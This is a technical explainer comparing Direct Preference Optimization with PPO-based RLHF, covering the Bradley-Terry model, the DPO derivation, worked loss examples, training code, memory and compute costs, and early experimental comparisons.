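# Direct Preference Optimization compared with PPO-based RLHF: costs, results and failure modes

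## How PPO-based RLHF and DPO learn from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and these probabilities determine how likely it is to produce any given response to a prompt. After pretraining on a large body of text, the model can write both good and bad answers. Comparisons are a convenient way to train it to favour the good ones, since people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal answer.

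In classic RLHF, developers train a separate model to predict human preference judgements. That model scores the language model's output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues. OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way and described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

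Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the newer method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that developers can train a language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss much like an ordinary classifier's, and skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

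### Preference pairs and the shared objective

Both methods learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred (winning) response $y_w$ and a rejected (losing) response $y_l$. The label records which response won but not by how much, and a second rater might have chosen differently. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so both methods need a model of preference that allows for noise.

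The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response with a reward 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher wins 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

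Given some reward function, the next question is what to do with it. From here on the language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the initial policy. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, so it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

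A learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could move far from those responses and produce poor text that scores highly. The best policy would also put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt.

### The PPO procedure

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The SFT model later becomes the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model.

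Next comes the reward model. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt; for InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer (which would output token probabilities) swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

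This is the negative log-probability of the labels under Bradley-Terry, with the learned reward $r_\phi$ in place of the hidden one. Because the labels determine rewards only up to an additive constant, OpenAI's team shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The reinforcement learning stage then runs as a loop without human involvement. Each iteration starts with rollouts, in which the current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts at this stage.

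Scoring follows. The reward model reads a finished rollout and outputs one score, and PPO credits that score to the last token. The KL penalty works differently, as *Safe RLHF* (2023) sets out: it applies at every token. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

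where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $t$. Summed over the response, these rewards give the score minus the penalty, which is the quantity inside the objective above.

One score at the end of several hundred tokens leaves open which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a fourth network beside the policy, the reference model and the reward model. This value model predicts, from a partial response, the total reward still to come. Call its prediction $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything generated before token $t$. The surprise at token $t$ is

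$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the prediction stands at 0.4 before a token and 0.9 after it, and the token cost 0.05 in KL penalty, the surprise is 0.45: things are going better than expected. PPO combines the surprises from token $t$ onwards into an advantage estimate,

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is generalized advantage estimation with a discount factor of 1, which *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT* (2025) describes as common practice in RLHF. The setting $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between bias and noise. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate relies on the value model's next prediction, so any error in that prediction carries into the update. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$, which is unbiased but noisy. The value model learns by regression,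 reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns from rollouts. OpenAI's team and Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, initialized the value model with the reward model's weights.

The last step changes the policy. Tokens with positive advantage should become more likely and tokens with negative advantage less so, but a large step on one batch can wreck the policy. PPO limits the step by clipping. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. PPO maximizes

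$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage improves the objective until the probability is 20% above its value at rollout time. Beyond that point, the term is flat and contributes no gradient. For a token with negative advantage, the term becomes flat once the probability is 20% below its rollout value. Clipping applies only in these directions because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If an update makes a token with positive advantage much less likely, the full gradient still pushes its probability back up.

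Clipping lets PPO make several passes over one batch of rollouts before generating the next. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, but −0.39, worse than random, with neither clipping nor a penalty. Unrestricted updates can also make a language model worse.

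PPO has two restraints that are easy to confuse. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes every iteration, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. A policy that takes only small steps can therefore still end up far from the reference model. After the update, the loop starts again with new rollouts. Zheng and colleagues point out that four models have to work together throughout, which increases memory use and training time.

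### Deriving DPO

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, known before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues start there. Fix one prompt and write out the KL term as an average over the policy's responses. The objective becomes the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Maximizing that is the same as dividing by $-\beta$ and minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

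This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator's values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now a true KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

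$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose there are only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 1. With beta at 1, the factor for the second response is $e \approx 2.72$, and its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40. With beta at 0.5, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the probability rises to 0.65.

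The formula is nearly useless for building a policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses that are 100 tokens long. PPO approaches $\pi^*$ without computing it.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

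So the reward of a response is beta times the log-ratio of two probabilities that any language model can compute, plus a term that is still out of reach. But that term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. It cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

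The probability of a human label now depends on the optimal policy and the reference model, with no reward model in sight. What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stands and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ then plays the part of the reward, and its name is the implicit reward. With it the DPO loss takes the same shape as the reward model's loss:

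$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not limit which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of reward functions related in this way includes a log-ratio of this form.

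The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one, so training focuses on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

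### One pair in numbers

This example uses a single preference pair and a beta of 0.1. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values around −40 are ordinary for a short answer.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability, policy | −39 | −42 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × log-ratio) | +0.1 | −0.4 |

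The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, $1 - (-4) = 5$. It measures how much training has widened the gap between the two responses relative to the reference model. Multiplying the margin by beta gives 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that value, 0.474.

Every DPO run starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so the initial margin is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693, whatever the data. Training has since reduced the gradient weight on this pair from 0.5 to 0.378. The reference model made the rejected response about 7 times as likely as the preferred one ($e^2$), and the policy now makes the preferred response about 20 times as likely as the rejected one ($e^3$).

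The 0.622 is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a rater would choose the preferred response. If the dataset contained this comparison many times and raters chose $y_w$ in 62% of cases, the loss would already be at its minimum. Real datasets mostly have one label per pair, in which case the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as long as the margin grows.

The loss depends only on the margin, so policies with different log-probabilities can have the same loss. A policy with log-probabilities of −42 and −45 also has a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.474, but its preferred response is about 7 times less likely than it was before training. This drop in likelihood is called likelihood displacement, and it happens in real training runs.

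### When the two methods share an optimum

Under ideal conditions, DPO is a more direct way to reach the same optimum as PPO-based RLHF, as its derivation suggests. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods attain the best achievable value of the objective under four conditions: infinite data, exact optimization, a reward model able to represent the true reward, and a policy model able to represent the optimal policy. Later sections show what happens when these conditions fail.

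One assumption is that the preference model is correct. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single reward, which rules out cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this assumption is unreasonable once a dataset pools many raters, as large datasets must. Both methods depend on it, so if it fails, they may still agree with each other while both misrepresent the raters.

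The preference data must also cover the kinds of response the policy may produce. The DPO loss includes log-probabilities only for responses in the dataset, so policies can have the same loss even if they treat other kinds of response very differently. Swamy and colleagues prove that, regardless of coverage, the two methods have the same set of optima when the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. But with thin data that set can be large, and two training runs can reach different optima within it.

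The model must also be flexible enough to represent the closed-form solution, which comes from a search over all possible probability distributions. A real network can produce only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of the problems this can cause. The example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The policy initially gives all three responses equal probability.

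If nearly all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third, the labels correctly favour the first. DPO can fit them only by increasing the number, which lowers the probability of the best response. Average reward therefore falls below its starting level, even with unlimited data labelled by the true reward function. Two-stage RLHF avoids this because it uses the rewards of all three responses when it updates the policy.

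The reward model can be the weak part of RLHF. OpenAI, for example, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion. Shi and colleagues show that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model cannot represent the true reward.

Finally, both methods must train all the way to the optimum. PPO applies the KL penalty to every rollout, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) observe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there. A DPO run that stops early or overfits a small dataset can therefore end up much closer to the reference model, or much farther from it, than beta would suggest.

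Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on the reference model. In the closed-form solution, the optimal policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected response equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by beta. In the worked pair, the reference gap is −2. With beta at 0.1, the true reward difference must exceed 0.2 for the optimal policy to rank the preferred response first. If the difference is only 0.1, the optimal gap is −1 and the policy still ranks the rejected response first. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases the two methods optimize different things, and that DPO can lower its loss while ranking the pair wrongly.

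Yang and colleagues are right that the loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely. A policy that gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −39 has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.644, down from 0.693. Their claim that the equivalence breaks is harder to accept, because $Z(x)$ cancels whichever response the optimal policy favours, and they grant that the RLHF optimum also makes the rejected response more likely when their condition fails. Their result reads better as a warning about the target that both methods share. If the reference model strongly favours a rejected response and beta is high, the exact solution of the objective favours it too.

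### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

PPO is an online method, meaning that the policy generates a new batch of responses to learn from in each training iteration. DPO in its original form is offline and learns from a fixed dataset. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained on a published Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations and used no responses from outside it.

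Preference data is on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. The Anthropic pairs were off-policy because they came from another large language model, whose identity Rafailov and colleagues did not know. To reduce the mismatch, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference model. If a developer instead samples both responses from the SFT model, has people label them, and starts DPO from that same model, the pairs are on-policy at first. They do not stay so for long, because each update changes the policy while the dataset stays fixed.

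DPO can also be trained online. Lambert describes a version in which the current model keeps generating new responses, fresh preference labels turn them into pairs, and the model trains on those pairs with the loss derived above. A gap between offline DPO and PPO may therefore come from the loss or from the data, and an experiment must vary them separately to find out which.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method without a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update and a KL penalty, and it can use a reward model or a verifiable reward. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct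 answer and 0 for a wrong one.

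## What DPO saves in engineering and computing

A developer who can run SFT already has most of what DPO needs. An SFT step runs the model on a prompt with an example answer, computes the log-probability of each token in the answer, and adjusts the weights to raise the average. A DPO step computes these log-probabilities for two answers and uses a different loss. PPO needs more models, a way to generate text during training, and usually much more time per run.

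### Turning an SFT loop into a DPO loop

This sketch handles one example at a time. The function `token_logps` runs a model on a prompt plus a response and returns the log-probability of each response token.

```
# SFT
loss = -token_logps(policy, prompt, answer).mean()

# DPO
pol_w = token_logps(policy, prompt, preferred).sum()
pol_l = token_logps(policy, prompt, rejected).sum()
with torch.no_grad():              # or load these two from disk
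    ref_w = token_logps(reference, prompt, preferred).sum()
    ref_l = token_logps(reference, prompt, rejected).sum()
margin = (pol_w - ref_w) - (pol_l - ref_l)
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * margin)

# both
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

For DPO, the data loader has to supply two responses per prompt. In TRL, an open-source library for fine-tuning language models, each example has a `prompt`, a `chosen` and a `rejected` field (Hugging Face, *DPO Trainer*). The code joins the prompt to each response, so a batch of 8 pairs contains 16 sequences.

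*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the code for the log-probability function. The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the code shifts the labels by one place and selects the log-probability of the token that actually followed. The code skips prompt tokens, which are labeled −100. SFT code often has the same mask already.

DPO must sum log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, while SFT usually averages them, and this difference is easy to miss when adapting SFT code. For two responses of 200 tokens each, averaging would shrink a margin of 5 to 0.025, and the loss would barely move from its starting value of 0.693.

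The reference model runs on the same two sequences but stores nothing for a backward pass. By default, TRL turns off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, in both models. With dropout on, the policy and its frozen copy would give different probabilities even before the first update. The loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published takes the log-probabilities as inputs and consists of only six assignments and a return statement.

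Since the reference model and the dataset stay fixed, the reference log-probabilities never change. A developer can compute them once, save them, and train without the reference model in memory. This means storing two numbers per pair, so the values for the 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs used for training in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) would fill about half a megabyte. TRL has an option to precompute these values, but it does not work with streamed datasets or with variants of DPO that update the reference model during training.

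Precomputing the reference model's log-probabilities also saves some computation. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass over one response takes one unit of compute and a backward pass takes two. SFT then takes 3 units per example, while DPO takes 8 per pair, 6 for the policy and 2 for the reference model. Over three passes through the data, precomputing cuts the total from 24 units per pair to 20, because the reference model runs only once.

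The rest of the SFT code works as before, because DPO still has one trainable network, one optimizer and a fixed dataset. Sharding code splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer values across GPUs in the same way for any loss. A checkpoint still consists of the weights, the optimizer and scheduler states, and a position in the dataset. TRL's DPO trainer wraps Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer and inherits its checkpointing and its settings for FSDP and DeepSpeed, two common sharding systems.

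If the developer supplies no reference model, TRL uses the policy as it stood when DPO training began. Recovering from a crash by loading the last checkpoint as a new starting model therefore also makes that checkpoint the reference model, and the margins start again from zero. Resuming the original run through the trainer's checkpoint option avoids this.

DPO also works with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the model's weights and train small matrices that are added to them. If a new adapter is trained on top of the SFT model, switching it off restores the reference model, so DPO doesn't need a separate copy of it.

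### What PPO adds

PPO needs a reward model and a value model in addition to the policy and the reference model, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists all four among its inputs.

PPO also has to generate text during training. Ordinary training code is slow at this, so developers typically add a specialized inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, as Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *G-Core*, a paper on a training system at Tencent. The trainer then has to send the engine the policy's new weights after each round of updates.

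With identical weights, the engine and the trainer can still assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because the engine is built for speed and the trainer for numerical precision. This makes the engine's rollouts slightly off-policy. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the mismatch biases the gradient and can destabilize training. TRL's default correction weights the update by the ratio of the two probabilities and limits how large or small that ratio can be.

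Engineers also have to decide where all these models run. If the models run on separate GPUs, they can work in parallel, but some GPUs sit idle until others finish. If they share GPUs and take turns, the system has to swap them in and out of memory. Wu and colleagues report that swapping a 32-billion-parameter model takes 30 to 60 seconds and that updating weights may take tens of seconds more. They consider this delay minor next to the tens of minutes that rollouts and training take. The delay becomes a bottleneck in methods that often discard responses and generate new ones, since each retry can require another swap.

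None of this coordination is necessary in offline DPO, where the responses are already in a file.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A parameter being trained takes much more memory than a frozen one, which the program only reads. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way of sharding models during training, gives a figure of 16 bytes per parameter for mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down as 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight.

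A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB of memory when it is being trained and 14 GB when it is frozen. The table assumes every model is this size.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO, precomputed reference values | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 252 GB |

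With perfect sharding, DPO would fit on two 80 GB GPUs and PPO would need four. Both need more memory in practice because these totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores for its backward pass. DPO has to store activations for two responses per prompt. PPO also needs space for the inference engine's cache of the text so far and, often, another 14 GB for the engine's own copy of the policy.

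Precision settings also change the memory totals. When given a model's name, TRL's DPO trainer loads the model in 32-bit precision by default, which uses 4 bytes per weight. A reference model in that format takes 28 GB instead of 14 GB.

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO only if the reward and value models are as large as the policy. By the same byte counts, InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need 3,150 GB, and its 6-billion-parameter reward and value models add only 108 GB. DPO therefore saves little memory when the reward and value models are much smaller than the policy.

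LoRA also narrows the gap. An adapter with 40 million parameters takes about 0.6 GB of memory to train, so DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 15 GB before activations. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured PPO with LoRA on a Llama model of about the same size. The models took up 53 GB, close to the size of four copies of the weights.

They then reduced this to 16 GB by keeping one copy of the base model with two adapters, one for the policy and one for the value model. With both adapters off, the base model served as the reference model and the reward model. They first had to train the base model both to imitate answers and to score them. With the freed memory, they raised the batch size from 1 to 4, and the time per sample fell from 18.8 seconds to 6.5.

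### Where PPO spends its time

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so generating a 500-token response takes about 500 forward passes in sequence. When DPO trains on a 500-token response, the response already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel in one forward pass.

Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on the UltraFeedback dataset with both methods. PPO took 3 days on a 256-size pod of TPUs, Google's AI chips, plus roughly 10 hours to train the reward model. DPO took 9 hours. PPO was therefore about nine times slower with the reward model included. Rollouts took more than 95% of PPO's training time. The comparison is rough because they used pods of two sizes for their runs and did not count the computing operations each method needed.

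They also tried to speed up PPO by generating responses to more prompts at once. The score in this table is an average over their benchmarks.

| Prompts per batch | Rollouts per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The larger batch made training five times faster but lowered the score by 0.6 points. A larger batch lets the hardware process many responses in parallel, but the policy then makes eight updates before it generates new ones, so by the last update it is learning from responses that an older version wrote. DPO on the same preference data scored 61.0, so the 12-hour run kept almost none of PPO's advantage over DPO.

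These results also suggest that the hardware was idle for much of the rollout time, which made up 95% of the total. If rollouts took 57 of the original 60 hours and the other 3 hours stayed the same, the larger batch cut rollout time to about 9 hours for the same number of responses. Later papers on training systems propose ways to recover this lost time without making the rollouts so stale.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *RLHFSpec* that generation takes more than 68% of the time in an RLHF iteration. They attribute part of this time to a few very long responses. In a dataset of one million real conversations with language models, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. Most of a batch therefore finishes early, and the hardware then waits for the few long responses.

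In one of their examples, a copy of the model working on 24 responses produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another with only one response left produced 103. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised the combined speed by 40%. Their system moves responses like this during generation. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass.

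Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, measured GPU utilization below 40% during generation. Their system starts several extra responses in each iteration, trains as soon as enough have finished, and carries the unfinished ones over to the next iteration. It also feeds each response to the reward model in chunks while the policy is still generating it. These changes cut the time to reach a given reward from 4,300 minutes to 2,300 for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and from nine days to less than four for a 3-billion-parameter model on older GPUs.

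The baseline in both cases was TRL's own PPO trainer, which may exaggerate the new system's speedup. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview still lists that trainer as experimental and without support for vLLM. Even with the speedup, the 7-billion-parameter run took 38 hours.

PPO systems can reduce waiting by letting generation run continuously and training on whatever is ready. Yan and colleagues found that this can slow learning and lower the quality of the final model when the rollouts are several updates old. PPO systems therefore have to trade speed against fresh data. Offline DPO avoids the waiting by training without fresh data.

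### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

Meta considered both DPO and PPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It reported that DPO required less compute for large models than on-policy algorithms such as PPO. It also found that DPO performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks like IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count.

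By the byte counts above, DPO with 405 billion parameters per model needs about 7,300 GB for the policy and the reference model, or 92 GPUs with 80 GB each. PPO with four models of that size needs twice as much, before counting the memory used for generation.

Even with DPO, Meta still trained a reward model and used it to select SFT data, typically generating 10 to 30 responses to a prompt and keeping the best one. It also went through six rounds of post-training and collected new preference labels in each. DPO let Meta avoid training a value model and running generation, scoring and training in one tightly coupled loop. Generation could run as a separate bulk job, which is much easier to keep efficient.

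Meta's experience is good evidence that DPO is practical at very large scale. It is weaker evidence about offline training, because Meta trained mainly on the newest preference data, which came from its best models from previous rounds.

### Where the saving shrinks

Both methods need preference labels, and DPO doesn't make them cheaper. If a suitable public dataset exists, the developer can train on it. Otherwise someone has to generate the responses and pay people or run another model to compare them.

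Generating those responses can take more work than PPO's rollouts. The PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues normally used one rollout for each of about 61,000 prompts. On-policy DPO pairs for the same prompts would require at least two responses to each, or about 122,000 in total. One fixed model can generate them all in large batches, with no weights to synchronize, so the job should run far more efficiently. But it is still large, and anyone who refreshes the data during training has to repeat it.

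Hyperparameter sweeps also add compute time. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of beta and three learning rates for DPO in pilot experiments. Running all nine combinations at 9 hours each would take 81 hours, about as long as one PPO run together with its reward model. PPO needs tuning too, and they tried four KL coefficients and several batch settings. Each DPO run takes less time, but a team that would run only one PPO configuration and many DPO configurations may save little.

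Online training has meanwhile become simpler. GRPO drops the value model, which saves 112 GB of PPO's 252 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy. With a verifiable reward, there is also no need for a reward model or for the labels and training run used to create it. Hugging Face sets GRPO's KL coefficient to zero by default, citing several studies that found the penalty unnecessary, so no reference model is needed either. Training then takes 112 GB for the policy, the same as DPO with precomputed reference values, plus whatever the inference engine uses.

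Developers who want online training no longer have to build the coordination software, though someone still has to run it and diagnose its failures. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists GRPO, an online method, among its stable trainers, together with SFT, DPO and reward modelling. A few lines of configuration set up GRPO in TRL with vLLM, either on the same GPUs as the trainer or on separate ones. The documentation's example script for a 70-billion-parameter model uses four eight-GPU machines for training and a fifth for generation.

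Generation still requires a lot of computation, and GRPO can increase it because it needs a group of responses to every prompt. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. Some methods discard such groups and sample again, which requires more generation. In Hugging Face's introductory example, GRPO takes about a day on eight GPUs to train a model with only half a billion parameters on mathematics problems.

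Verifiable rewards also make DPO less expensive, because a program that checks answers can build preference pairs from correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, without a human rater or a reward model. For tasks with checkable answers, the difference in compute between DPO and GRPO therefore depends mainly on how many responses each method needs and how often the policy has to generate new ones. For open-ended tasks such as writing advice, GRPO usually still needs a learned reward model or another model as a judge, so DPO keeps more of its original saving.

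## How DPO and PPO compare in experiments

Experiments comparing DPO with PPO have produced conflicting results. DPO did better in the earliest, from 2023, but PPO did better in two larger studies in 2024. PPO's lead was wide in competitive programming in one study and less than a point across a broad set of benchmarks in the other. Later results are also mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, the rewards and how carefully each method was tuned.

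### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, the team measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps.

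DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also beat PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's scores, which is odd because those runs used better information than DPO and optimized the same objective. The most likely explanation is that PPO was optimizing poorly, even though the team had tuned it and normalized its rewards.

The summarization task used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods learned from an existing set of human comparisons, and GPT-4 then compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. On news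 articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

Human raters also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, in 58% of direct comparisons. GPT-4's choices in the same comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to pick the more informative and concise summary, and 47% when told to consider only the important information. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did under the simpler prompt. A lead of a few points with an AI judge can therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

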